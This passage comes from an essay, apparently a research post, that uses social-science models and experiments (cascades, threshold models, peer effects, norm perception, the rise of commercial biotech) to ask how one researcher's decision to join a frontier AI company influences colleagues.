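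Real people also don't follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave simulated people a small chance of acting too early or holding back too long. When people followed their thresholds exactly, groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical spread reached nearly full participation about a quarter of the time and failed otherwise. With a little randomness, every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted early at the point where participation would have stalled. Randomness helped much less in groups of ten, where the outcome remained hard to predict. One person's refusal might therefore make a lasting difference in a small research group, but is unlikely to in a field of thousands.

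These models apply to AI researchers only if they care how many of their peers have accepted such jobs. Rioters care how many others have joined partly because the police are less likely to catch any one of them in a large crowd. For a researcher, the nearest equivalent is probably that disapproval is easier to bear when peers face it too.

### Opinions that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a government that seems unshakeable can lose its support after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size. He called hiding one's views in this way "preference falsification", which he defined in a later book as publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one a person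 would express without social pressure (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). In an interview with Persuasion, he gave the Russian Revolution of 1917 as an example and said such events would be easy to foresee if people's preferences were visible.

Preference falsification is when an individual misrepresents their own views, whereas pluralistic ignorance is when members of a group are mistaken about one another's views. One often leads to the other, but not always. If everyone in a laboratory knows that their colleagues are only being polite about a friend's new job, those colleagues are falsifying their preferences, but nobody is fooled. Bicchieri's Oregon landlords, on the other hand, misjudged one another without hiding their views from interviewers.

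Suppose that 14 of the 20 people in a department privately think capabilities work at the present pace is wrong, but each will say so only after hearing three others do it. Nobody speaks first, and a new student reasonably concludes that the department approves. Then one of the other six joins OpenAI. This makes objecting more awkward, so each of the 14 now wants to hear four others first. Nothing visible has changed, because nobody was objecting before. But if three of them spoke up now, perhaps after some alarming news, the other 11 would stay silent, whereas before she left they would have joined in.

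The effect of joining could therefore stay hidden until something tested it, and a researcher who looked only at public behaviour would miss it. The department could also correct its mistake without anyone having to speak up first, by holding an anonymous poll and publishing the result. Once the 14 knew they were a majority, they would have much less reason to keep quiet.

This account applies to AI only if many researchers disapprove of capabilities work, hide their disapproval, and mistake their colleagues' silence for approval. Researchers seem unlikely to be hiding fear of the technology, since so many employees have voiced it publicly. It is more plausible that they hide what they think of one another's jobs. Someone can sign a petition about the pace of AI development without implying that a friend who works at an AI company should resign.

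### What an observer learns from one hire

In the threshold model, people respond to the number of others who act. They may also treat a particular person's decision to join as evidence about the company's conduct. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, shows how much this endorsement should change their view.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company is careful, and that a certain researcher would be 60 percent likely to join if it is careful and 30 percent likely if it isn't. In 100 such cases, the company would be careful in 50, and the researcher would join in 30 of those. It would be careless in the other 50, and she would join in 15 of those. The company is careful in 30 of the 45 cases where she joins, so news of her joining should raise the observer's estimate to 67 percent.

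If the pay is so high that the researcher would join a careless company with probability 0.5, she would join in 30 careful cases and 25 careless ones. The estimated chance that the company is careful then rises only to 30/55, or about 55 percent. Anything else that would attract her to either sort of company, such as good computers or old friends on the staff, also weakens the signal.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, so the person's overall likelihood of joining doesn't matter. A fierce critic of the industry might have a 0.2 chance of joining a careful company and a 0.02 chance of joining a careless one. If she joins, an observer who thought the company had a 50 percent chance of being careful should raise that estimate to 91 percent. If the person who joins is an enthusiast who had a 0.9 chance of joining either sort of company, the estimate should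 stay at 50 percent.

The ratio also helps to explain which parts of a disclaimer like Carlsmith's can weaken the signal. A list of the company's faults may not weaken it, because a reader can reason that the company must be good in other ways if he joined despite them. His statement that someone could be right to work at Anthropic even if the company were bad for the world weakens it more. A reader who believed that statement might put his chance of joining at 0.6 if the company were careful and 0.55 if it were careless, and would then raise her estimate that it is careful only to 52 percent. This calculation covers only her opinion of the company, not of the job.

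Refusals are evidence too. With the original probabilities, the researcher declines 20 times out of 50 when the company is careful and 35 times out of 50 when it is careless, so a refusal should lower the estimate to 20/55, or 36 percent. But observers seldom hear about refusals. Suppose 20 researchers with the same probabilities receive offers, decide independently, and nine accept. Someone who hears only about the nine, and forgets that others may have declined, will double the odds nine times and put the chance that the company is careful above 99 percent. Someone who also knows about the 11 refusals will put it at about 52 percent, because nine acceptances is midway between the 12 expected if the company is careful and the six expected if it is careless.

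In this model, a company's gain from hiring well-known worriers also shrinks quickly. If each new hire doubles the odds, the estimate rises from 50 percent to 67, then 80, 89 and 94. The first hire adds 17 percentage points and the fourth adds 5.

That calculation assumes that each recruit decided independently. Ten independent recruits would multiply the odds that the company is careful by 1,024, which is close to proof. But if nine of them simply followed the first, and would have followed her into a careless company just as readily, their choices add no information and the estimate should stay at 67 percent. If the followers were slightly choosy, each joining with probability 0.9 if the company was careful and 0.85 if it wasn't, the nine would raise the estimate only to 77 percent. An observer who counts recruits without accounting for copying will be far too confident that the company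 is careful.

Joining can work as a signal only if AI researchers know something about the companies that observers don't, and that knowledge affects their decisions. A well-connected safety researcher probably has such knowledge, at least from friends on the staff. A student who has read the same news reports as everyone else may not, in which case her accepting an offer is mostly evidence about her own preferences.

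### When copying is sensible

Copying other people can be rational. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Based on what everyone knows, restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. 99 of them favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to choose first, and goes to A. The second person infers the first one's tip, which cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51 percent and goes to A as well. She would have gone to A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. Everyone ends up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

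In what economists call an informational cascade, later people follow earlier people's choices instead of their own information. Banerjee gives academics who choose to work on whatever topic is currently "hot" as a possible example. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch developed the idea at the same time in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), with more attention to how cascades end.

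Their version fits job offers fairly well. Suppose researchers receive offers from a company one after another. Each forms a private impression of whether it is a good place to work, and these impressions are right 70 percent of the time. Each candidate also sees what earlier candidates did, but not what they thought. The first candidate follows her impression, so the second can infer it from her choice. If his impression agrees with hers, he does the same. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. When the first two have both joined, the third should join even if her impression is bad, because the first candidate's impression must have been good and the second's probably was. Since the third would have joined whatever she thought, the fourth learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision, as does everyone after him.

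A run of refusals can start the same way if the first two candidates decline. If one joins and the other declines, the next candidate is in the same position as the first.

Very little information can start such a run. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that if each person's impression is right with probability p, a long line of people will settle on the right choice with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. When p is 0.7, thousands of researchers choosing in turn would have a 75 percent chance of settling on the right choice, only slightly better than the 70 percent chance of one researcher relying on her own impression. If they had pooled their impressions, they would almost certainly have chosen correctly.

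For the same reason, the run is easy to stop. After the first two candidates have joined, their choices alone make it about 75 percent likely that the company is a good place to work, and that figure stays the same whether ten people have joined or ten thousand. A candidate with a bad impression puts the likelihood at 57 percent and still joins. If someone then publishes an unfavourable report that is no more reliable than one candidate's impression, the general estimate falls to 57 percent, and the next candidate with a bad impression puts it at 36 percent and declines. Candidates' choices again depend on their own impressions, so others can learn from those choices. A resignation letter might have this effect even if it contained only a little new information.

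Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest a possible real case among 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village. A new hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and by 1947, two years after its introduction, 60 percent of the growers had adopted it. By 1949 only 3 percent were still using it, because the villagers had decided the maize tasted worse.

People who seem better informed have a disproportionate influence in this model. If the first candidate is known to be even slightly more reliable than the rest, the second will defer to her instead of tossing a coin, and so will everyone else. Everyone's choice then depends on one person's impression. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note in their later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept junior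 judges from simply following their elders. AI companies have good reason to do the opposite and recruit the most respected people first. If they succeed, the first famous recruit could strongly influence later candidates, while the hundredth person to follow could have almost no effect on them.

Cascades depend on people seeing what others chose without learning why. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in the review that if later candidates could also see earlier candidates' information, they would eventually settle on the right choice. A recruit who publishes what she knows about a company, good and bad, therefore makes a cascade less likely, even if her reasons persuade nobody. LessWrong readers have plenty of such explanations, so they are less likely to join a cascade than an engineer who knows only that three admired colleagues have gone to Google DeepMind.

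The model also requires a limit on how strong anyone's private information can be. *How fragile are information cascades?*, a 2017 paper, notes that wrong cascades do not form without such a limit, because somebody will eventually know enough to go against the crowd, and others will notice. A former employee who had seen a company ignore a serious danger might be in that position, if she were free to talk about it.

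Candidates must also want roughly the same thing from a job. Someone who cares mainly about safety learns little from the choice of someone who joined for the salary. And candidates must be copying others because they think those others know better. Someone who joins because refusing would offend her friends is conforming to avoid a penalty. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this sort of conformity is much harder to disrupt, so one critical report would not be enough to end it.

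### The social multiplier

A simpler way to estimate the effect of joining is to ask how many others each recruit brings in. Suppose each person who enters the industry leads 0.2 others to enter on average, for example by raising each of 20 peers' chances of entering by one percentage point. Those 0.2 people lead another 0.04 to enter, who lead another 0.008, and so on. The total, including the original recruit, is 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25 people.

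Economists call this total the social multiplier. In *The Social Multiplier*, Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002) derive the same formula for large groups whose members respond to one another's behaviour, and observe that multipliers are rarely large unless the figure corresponding to 0.2 is at least a third. At a third the total is 1.5, and at a half it is 2. The multiplier is usually smaller when people respond to others' fixed characteristics instead of their behaviour, because the effect then stops after one step. At 0.2, it would be 1.2 instead of 1.25. This could happen in AI if people followed a recruit because she was famous, but nobody then followed them.

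A recruit adds fewer people to the industry if someone else would have taken the job anyway. If there is an 80 percent chance that someone else would have filled the post and influenced others just as much, she adds an average of only 0.2 people directly, and 0.25 with the multiplier included (0.2 × 1.25). If the people who follow her into the industry are equally replaceable, the total falls to about 0.21.

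Replaceability does not reduce the part of a person's influence that comes from her own reputation. Suppose a famous researcher would induce 0.5 people to enter, while her replacement, like everybody else, would induce 0.2. Each ordinary entrant then adds 1.25 people in total, including those who follow. If the researcher joins, the total is 1 + (0.5 × 1.25), or 1.625. If she declines, there is an 80 percent chance that a replacement joins and adds 1.25, so the expected total is 1. Her decision therefore makes a difference of 0.625 people, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary candidate. Even if the replacement were certain to accept, she would still make a difference of 0.375, entirely because of her reputation.

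Nobody has measured how much one person's choice of an AI career influences other people's choices, and people who try to measure such influence elsewhere often get it wrong. Angrist (2013), in *The Perils of Peer Effects*, warns that researchers often see members of a group behaving alike and conclude that they are influencing one another, when they may have been alike to begin with. Glaeser and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying students at Dartmouth College, which assigned roommates at random. They found only weak effects on academic achievement but strong ones on joining social groups, with a multiplier of 1.4 among the eight or so students on a floor and 2.2 among the 28 in a dormitory. They also calculated a multiplier of 8.2 for crime across the United States, but said they didn't necessarily believe in social influence on that scale.

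A study of Norwegian fathers comes closer to the situation of colleagues watching one another's career choices. *Peer Effects in Program Participation* (Dahl, Løken and Mogstad, 2013) uses a reform that gave fathers a month of paid leave if their child was born after 1 April 1993. Whether a child was born just before or just after that date was more or less chance, so the paper compares the colleagues of fathers who narrowly qualified with the colleagues of fathers who narrowly missed out. All of these colleagues qualified when they later had children of their own, but those who had worked with a qualifying father were 3.5 percentage points more likely to take leave. Qualifying had raised the first fathers' own use of leave by 32 points, so the result implies that each father who took leave made a colleague about 11 points more likely to take it too.

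The effect was larger when the first father was a senior manager, and it grew as one father influenced the next. For the third and later colleagues to have children, more than half of the total effect came indirectly, through others who had followed the first father. Diallo and Lange used the same design to study a similar reform in Quebec in *Peer effects at work on parental leave*, and found a smaller effect of 3 to 6 points.

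These figures do not transfer directly to AI. The fathers' leave was short and paid, and the law protected their jobs during it. Dahl and colleagues think the first fathers mainly showed others how an employer would react. A researcher considering OpenAI has much more at stake, and already knows that OpenAI wants her to join. Multiplying 11 points by a department of 20 does not work either. It would give 2.2 further entries per recruit, and the multiplier formula works only when that figure is below one. Above one, each round of recruits would be larger than the last until the company ran out of candidates or posts.

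The multiplier applies to AI only if each new recruit encourages others about as much as the one before and the companies have room to hire them, which oversubscribed safety teams may not. A recruit could also discourage others from joining. If her move dismayed her old colleagues, and each person who joined put off 0.2 others in this way, the formula would give 1/(1 + 0.2). Her joining would then add only about 0.83 people to the industry, before accounting for replacement.

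## What experiments show about visible behaviour and perceived norms

The multiplier formula depends on how strongly one person's choice influences another's, and the most reliable way to measure that is to randomise who sees which choices. Nobody can randomly assign researchers to AI companies, but psychologists and economists have run randomised experiments in schools, laboratories and online surveys. They varied who set an example, how many people set it, or what observers knew about one another's opinions.

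### Whose example people follow

In *Changing climates of conflict*, Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016) describe an attempt to reduce bullying and other conflict in 56 New Jersey schools with 24,191 students. They first mapped each school's social network. Then they randomly selected some of the schools and, in each one, encouraged a random group of 20 to 32 students to take a public stand against conflict.

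Students at these schools talked with friends about reducing conflict and wore anti-bullying wristbands more often than students at the other schools, according to the Youth Endowment Fund (2024), which is helping to pay for an English version of the programme. It is less clear whether they behaved better. The original paper reported a 30 percent fall in disciplinary reports of conflict. Two years later Paluck and colleagues corrected this to 25 percent, because they had rounded too early and divided an adjusted estimate by an unadjusted average. They also noted that the overall effect on these reports was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

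Disciplinary reports fell more where the group happened to include more "social referents", well-connected students who attracted a lot of attention from the others. Since group members were chosen at random, this is fairly good evidence that some students' examples have more influence. A social referent need not be known outside the school. Among doctoral students, the equivalent may be a popular labmate whom nobody outside the department has heard of, so the recruits who most influence their peers may not be the ones who make the news.

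The experiment, however, tested the effect of organised groups rather than one student's decision. Adults had set up the groups for the purpose, and they made up roughly 5 to 7 percent of an average school. *Grassroots*, from the Education Endowment Foundation, describes the English version, in which about 30 pupils meet a trained assistant every fortnight for ten sessions, plan activities, put up posters and hand out wristbands. A randomised trial is under way, and its report on attendance is due in 2027. Someone who joins an AI company seldom campaigns for her friends to do the same, though she may if the company asks her to recruit them.

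A study of solar panels comes closer to isolating the effect of one person's example. Between 2012 and 2015, the Solarize CT campaign in Connecticut offered households a group price on panels and relied on a volunteer in each town to recruit neighbours. *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) found that, across 58 towns, volunteers who installed panels through the campaign themselves recruited 62.8 percent more residents than those who did not. A near-final draft gave 38 percent across 56 towns, which suggests the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

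The volunteers decided for themselves whether to install panels, so those who did may have been keener and therefore more persuasive. To get around this, Kraft-Todd and colleagues used the suitability of the volunteers' roofs, which affected whether they could install panels but presumably not how persuasive they were. The effect remained when they relied only on the differences in installation that roofs could explain. They also ran survey experiments with random assignment. In one, 200 people read an appeal from a volunteer and rated how likely they would be to install panels, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 if the volunteer had installed panels himself and 3.97 if he had not.

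Another of these experiments is relevant to disclaimers like Carlsmith's. The 399 participants also imagined overhearing the volunteer say in confidence what he thought of solar panels. The average rating was 4.89 when he had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when he had installed panels but privately thought they were a poor choice. In the simpler experiment, people had apparently treated his panels as evidence of what he believed, and that evidence mattered much less when participants knew his opinion.

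Someone who knows only that a researcher has joined Anthropic may likewise infer that she thinks well of the company. If she stated her views frankly, people could largely rely on those instead. Her statement would have to be as believable as a private remark they had overheard, but Carlsmith's essay probably was that believable, since it criticised his new employer.

The result seems to conflict with Bicchieri and Xiao's dictator game, in which players followed what others had done and ignored what others thought right, but participants in the two studies were making different decisions. Someone deciding whether solar panels are worth having will care about an owner's honest opinion of them, whereas a player deciding how much money to keep may care more about whether others kept it too.

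Kraft-Todd and colleagues base their account on a theory about which actions are convincing. If someone tells you that a wild mushroom is safe, you'll believe her more readily once she has eaten one, because eating it would seriously harm her if she were lying. Taking a job at a frontier AI company doesn't show trust in the same way, since the salary is just as welcome to someone who distrusts the company. By this reasoning, people should learn more from a researcher who takes a large pay cut to join, or from a costly exit, in which an employee gives up something visible, such as unvested shares, to leave.

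The theory also suggests that actions matter for unusual behaviour, when an observer can't rely on what everyone else does. In a further experiment, 1,206 people read about campaigns for four less accepted habits, such as buying only second-hand goods or replacing lawns with more sustainable plants. An organiser who practised the habit was again more persuasive, but the effect was less than half as large as in the first survey experiment. All the survey experiments measured intentions, which people can state without acting on them.

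### How large a minority has to be

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many people it takes to overturn an established habit. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, looked at a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, yet every group quickly settled on one name.

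A few accomplices of the researchers then began using a different name and stuck to it. In the five groups where they made up less than a quarter of the members, on average only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 percent, at least 72 percent of the others switched. The largest minority that failed to spread the new name made up 21 percent of its group.

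A calculation shows why a modest difference in the size of the minority can matter. Suppose a participant remembers her last 12 rounds, about the memory length that fitted the players' behaviour, and switches once more than half of those partners have used the new name. If a minority of 15 percent uses the new name and everyone else keeps to the old one, the chance that she remembers enough uses to switch is about 1 in 1,500 at any given moment. With a minority of 25 percent, the chance is about 1 in 70. Over dozens of rounds, somebody in the group will probably switch, and everyone else will then meet the new name more often.

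In one pair of groups, the successful minority had one more member than the unsuccessful one. Centola and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to that extra person, much as replacing one rioter ended Granovetter's riot. But the groups also consisted of different people, and a single comparison can't rule out luck.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal figure, and their game differs from a career choice, so their result doesn't show that AI companies could no longer recruit if a quarter of researchers refused to work for them. Every player in the game wanted to match her partner and had no reason to care which name they used. A researcher loses little if her friends work elsewhere, but she may care a great deal about the salary or the risk of catastrophe. In the team's simulations, a bias towards the established name raised the necessary minority only slightly,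 but a mild preference for a name is very different from a moral objection.

The accomplices also never wavered. Students who say they would refuse a job at Google DeepMind, but would reconsider if offered one, are not committed in the same way. People who have already joined may be more committed, since they have moved house, made friends at work and started to earn shares. In a department that nobody has yet left for an AI company, the first few to go would be the determined minority. But they would have an important disadvantage, because a student who has left for San Francisco no longer sees her old department every day, while the accomplices kept meeting the other players.

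The groups in Paluck's schools were a much smaller share of the population, but they could succeed without converting everyone. A minority too small to overturn a convention might still change how some people behave.

### Good and bad examples

One other person's example can be enough to influence people when it gives them an excuse to do something profitable. In *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022) gave 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania 20 opportunities to give money to a charity or take money from it. The student and the charity each started every round with $10. Participants in separate surveys had judged taking from the charity to be the least appropriate choice, yet more than two-fifths of the students took something in the first round, before they knew what anyone else had done.

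After that, some students learned nothing about the others, and their behaviour hardly changed. They took an average of 49 cents a round more than they had at the start. Other students, in groups of two or four, could see every earlier decision by the rest of their group, and they took an average of $2.19 a round more. For each dollar the others took, on average, a student left the charity about 24 cents worse off in the next round. Seeing others give had no detectable effect. Students in groups of two, who saw only one other person's choices, behaved much like those in groups of four.

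At the start of the session, all the students had answered a trivia question about when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series. The result changed when students could also see whether the others in their group had answered it correctly, because good examples began to matter. Each dollar that others gave made a student about 20 cents more generous, while each dollar they took made her about 12 cents less generous. The average student took only 75 cents more per round than at the start.

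Bicchieri and colleagues think the answers gave students a sense of belonging to the same group, and that people who identify with a group pay attention to all of its members' behaviour, not just the convenient part. The charities did worst in groups whose members had split evenly between right and wrong answers, which fits this explanation. But Bicchieri and colleagues concede that they would need another condition, with randomly generated answers, to be sure that similarity caused the effect. The stakes were also low, since they paid out on the choices of only one student in each session of 12 to 18.

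A researcher who wants OpenAI's salary but feels she ought to refuse it faces a similar temptation. If strangers in her field join, she may treat their choices as permission and overlook those who don't. Refusals by people she identifies with could influence her just as much, but only if she hears about them, and most refusals stay private.

Making refusals public might also help because people may be more willing to do something admirable if others will find out. Carattini and colleagues (2022) tested advertisements for a scheme that lets people share solar power, and found that interest rose by up to 30 percent when the advertisements mentioned "green reports", which would make members' behaviour visible to others. A public list of researchers who had turned down frontier AI companies could attract signers in the same way, although some would worry about future employers reading it.

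Bicchieri and colleagues also tested whether the norm itself changes. In a further experiment with 174 students, they found evidence that people who repeatedly see others take from the charity come to consider it less inappropriate. This is close to the claim that joining makes others less willing to disapprove, but that effect requires some disapproval to begin with. The students recognised a rule against taking from charity, whereas a recruit has no comparable rule to weaken in a department where everybody already regards Google DeepMind as a fine place to work.

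### What people think others think

Experimenters can also tell people directly what others think, without relying on anyone's example. The best-known case comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say over whether their wives work. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 from Riyadh neighbourhoods in sessions of 30. The average man knew half the others in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many of the others had agreed, even though they could earn money by guessing correctly.

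The researchers then told half the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a mobile app that matched women with jobs. Among men who had not heard the figure, 23 percent chose the app, and hearing it raised that share by 9 percentage points. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. Wives of men who had heard the figure were 10 percentage points more likely to have applied for a job outside the home, from a base of 6 percent, and 5 points more likely to have had an interview, from a base of 1 percent. They also appeared more likely to have a job, but the sample was too small to be sure. These results rely on the husbands' reports. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University,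 found that both men and women also underestimated support for women's employment. The pattern differed markedly when the questions were about how a mother's work affects her family, so people who misjudge their peers on one question may not misjudge them on a closely related one.

Information about others can also make people more willing to do something that many consider shameful. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) studied this in 2018 with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area, where the 2016 presidential election had been close. Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area and Hillary Clinton the county, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants about his victory and others about hers. They then offered everyone a dollar to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. They promised half the participants anonymity, while the other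 half had reason to think that people from their area would see their decision.

Among participants who had read about Clinton's victory, 30 percent authorised the donation in private, but only 20 percent did so when others might see it. Among those who had read about Trump's victory, the figures were 31 and 33 percent. The news of Trump's victory removed people's reluctance to show hostility to immigration but did not make them more hostile in private. They apparently lost this reluctance because they thought more of their neighbours agreed. On average, they guessed that 50 percent of local voters held a strongly anti-immigrant view, while those who had read about Clinton guessed 43 percent.

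A follow-up experiment measured how harshly observers judge such behaviour. About 1,800 self-identified Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave significantly more to people who had donated publicly in areas Trump had won than to other donors. People who had donated publicly in areas Clinton had won received about as much as people who had donated privately in either kind of area. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a public donation in an area Trump had won is weaker evidence of the donor's beliefs, because the donor may only have been trying to please the neighbours.

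The same reasoning would predict a trade-off as jobs at frontier AI companies become more common. The work could become more socially acceptable, because critics may judge each new recruit less harshly when they can put her choice down to convention or peer pressure. But they would also learn less from her choice about what she thinks of the company, so it could count for much less as an endorsement.

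An official decision by a few people can change what people think the majority believes, just as election results and surveys of many people can. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people five times, before and after the US Supreme Court ruled in June 2015 that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Participants' own attitudes did not change, but they became more likely to think that other Americans supported gay marriage. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of the research team, reports that the rise in perceived support was twice as large as the rise in actual support over the previous 15 years.

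Since the ruling applied to everyone, the survey had no comparison group. Before the decision, Tankard and Paluck also ran a randomised experiment in which participants read a fictitious expert opinion that a favourable ruling was either very likely or very unlikely. The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* reports that participants who expected a favourable ruling were more accepting of gay marriage themselves and also thought that others were more accepting. Attitudes may therefore be less fixed than the survey suggests, and they may also change over a longer period. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes research linking legalisation to a decline in bias, which was sharper in states that had passed their own legislation.

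The Court's 2022 decision to overturn the constitutional right to abortion had a different effect. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2024) interviewed people before a draft of the ruling leaked, after the leak and after the official decision. Again, the ruling did not directly change people's own opinions. But people came to believe that more Americans supported abortion rights, the opposite of what the decision might have implied. Clark and colleagues attribute this to extensive coverage of opposition to the ruling. The celebrations in 2015 may have had a similar influence, although the surveys can't separate their effect from that of the ruling itself.

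If the same is true in AI, the reaction to a well-known researcher's move may change perceived norms more than the move itself. Someone who saw Carlsmith's friends congratulate him would get a very different impression of what the field approves of from someone who saw Elmore's one-word reply. A company therefore might not gain legitimacy from a famous hire, because a loud enough protest could convince observers that more people object to the company than they had thought.

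### How far the results apply to AI researchers

These experiments involved much less money than a career choice does. The Pittsburgh participants who cared about their reputation had to give up a dollar to protect it, and a student in the charity game could gain at most $10 from the one round that might count. Choices over such small sums can't show how many researchers would turn down a frontier AI company's salary to avoid their colleagues' disapproval.

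The best evidence that perceived norms can affect decisions about paid work comes from another part of the Saudi study. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, which they could do by telephone from home or face to face in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. Only 18 percent chose the malls. The share was 15 points higher when the company first told women that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. The share who turned up for the work outside the home also rose, from 15 to 26 percent. These are large effects from one piece of information, though the choice was about only one day's work.

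But in that experiment the information and the extra money favoured the same choice. The same would be true for a researcher who is attracted by an offer from OpenAI and learns that her colleagues wouldn't mind her taking it. If she learned that they would mind, the money and their disapproval would favour opposite choices. The Saudi result is therefore better evidence that approval can draw people into lucrative work than that disapproval can keep them out of it. The charity game suggests the same, since students who had nothing in common copied the profitable example and ignored the generous one.

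Strong prior views probably limit the effect on researchers' beliefs more than the effect on their actions. In Pittsburgh, news about the election changed people's public donations but not their private ones. In Riyadh, most of the men already supported women's employment, and the information seems mainly to have made them more willing to act on that view. Someone who is convinced that capabilities work is wrong is unlikely to change her mind because a labmate joins Anthropic, but she may stop saying so to colleagues. A labmate's move is more likely to change the plans of someone who already wanted to join but worried about what others would think.

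AI researchers also choose their departments, their friends and the forums they read, whereas experimenters assigned the participants in these studies to groups. Researchers can drift away from people whose choices dismay them, so people with similar views may end up together. Angrist's warning about mistaking similarity for influence therefore applies here too. This sorting could also strengthen the influence they do have on each other, if people respond more to those they identify with.

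The effect of a visible choice also depends on how well researchers already know one another's opinions. In a further survey in Saudi Arabia, men who often discussed whether women should work outside the home misjudged other men's views only slightly, while those who rarely discussed it misjudged them badly. If the same pattern holds here, readers of LessWrong, who argue about AI companies constantly, should have a fairly good idea of what their peers think, and seeing one more person join should do little to change it. A visible choice would probably have more influence in an ordinary computer science department where the subject never comes up, because people there have little other evidence of what their colleagues think.

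The Saudi design would be easy to adapt to such a department. An experimenter could privately ask its members whether they thought it acceptable to do capabilities work at a frontier AI company, have them guess how many colleagues agreed, and tell a random half the true figure. Everyone could then choose between a gift card and an introduction to a recruiter at one of the companies. If the information changed how many people chose the introduction, that would show researchers' interest in these jobs depends on what they think their colleagues approve of. Testing whether one person's choice can change that belief would require a second experiment, in which some participants also learned that a particular colleague had just accepted such a job.

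## How commercial work became acceptable among academic biologists

Nobody appears to have run that experiment on researchers, so the best evidence from a real profession is historical. In the 1970s, American biologists who tried to profit from their research faced open hostility from colleagues. By the 1990s, founding or advising a company was an ordinary part of a successful career. Sociologists and economists have since reconstructed thousands of those careers to find out whether biologists went into business because people around them had.

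### From hostility to acceptance

Stuart and Ding (2006), in *When Do Scientists Become Entrepreneurs?*, trace academic scientists' hostility toward commercial work to an ideal described by the sociologist Robert Merton, that discoveries belong to the whole scientific community and that scientists can claim only recognition for them. Scientists often fell short of this ideal, but it gave opponents of commercial work a respectable argument. Derek Bok, then president of Harvard, warned in 1982 that professors with companies might keep findings secret until they could patent them.

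The two discoveries that launched the biotechnology industry show how strong the feeling against commercial work was. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and their co-workers published a way of joining and copying pieces of DNA. Cohen let Stanford patent it only after the head of its licensing office vigorously urged him to, and he gave the university his third of the royalties. Boyer at first kept his claim to a share, but gave it up after his university began investigating industrial research on campus and many of his colleagues turned on him. The patents eventually earned more than $250 million. Georges Köhler and César Milstein, who worked out how to produce identical antibodies in 1975, thought it would be wrong to seek a patent.

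Henry Etzkowitz tracked the change in attitudes by interviewing academics at eight American universities in 1984, 1988 and 1992. His *The Second Academic Revolution and the Rise of Entrepreneurial Science* (2001) describes how Harvard's administration proposed in 1980 to invest in a company based on a professor's research. The faculty objected so strongly that Bok, Harvard's president, withdrew the plan. In 1988 Harvard announced a joint venture with its medical school, and nobody reported any opposition on campus. The cases differ somewhat because medical schools had always been more comfortable with industry, but even a medical school's venture would probably have caused a row in 1980.

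Academics also found new ways to justify what they were doing. They spoke of "limited secrecy", which meant delaying publication just long enough to file for a patent. One scientist Etzkowitz interviewed for an earlier paper recalled that a professor trying to make money had been anathema until biotechnology came along.

Some biologists never accepted the change. *Standing on Shifting Terrain* (2002), by Jason Owen-Smith and Walter Powell, draws on interviews with more than 80 scientists on two campuses. Some eminent researchers still refused to patent anything. Other scientists, whom Owen-Smith and Powell call reluctant entrepreneurs, patented their findings through their universities to keep companies from restricting the research. One of them held more than five patents, although he thought commerce endangered university science. A colleague who knew only about his patents would have taken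 him for an enthusiast. Counting safety researchers at AI companies as supporters of those companies risks the same mistake.

### Reconstructing 6,000 careers

Stuart and Ding counted a scientist as an entrepreneur from the year she first founded a biotechnology company or joined the scientific advisory board of one. These boards are panels of outside scientists who advise a company, typically in return for shares. Stuart and Ding searched the filings of 533 American biotechnology firms that had applied to sell shares to the public by January 2002 and found 917 such entrepreneurs among university scientists with American doctorates, 190 of them founders and 727 advisers. Companies that failed early or stayed private are missing, so the true number was higher.

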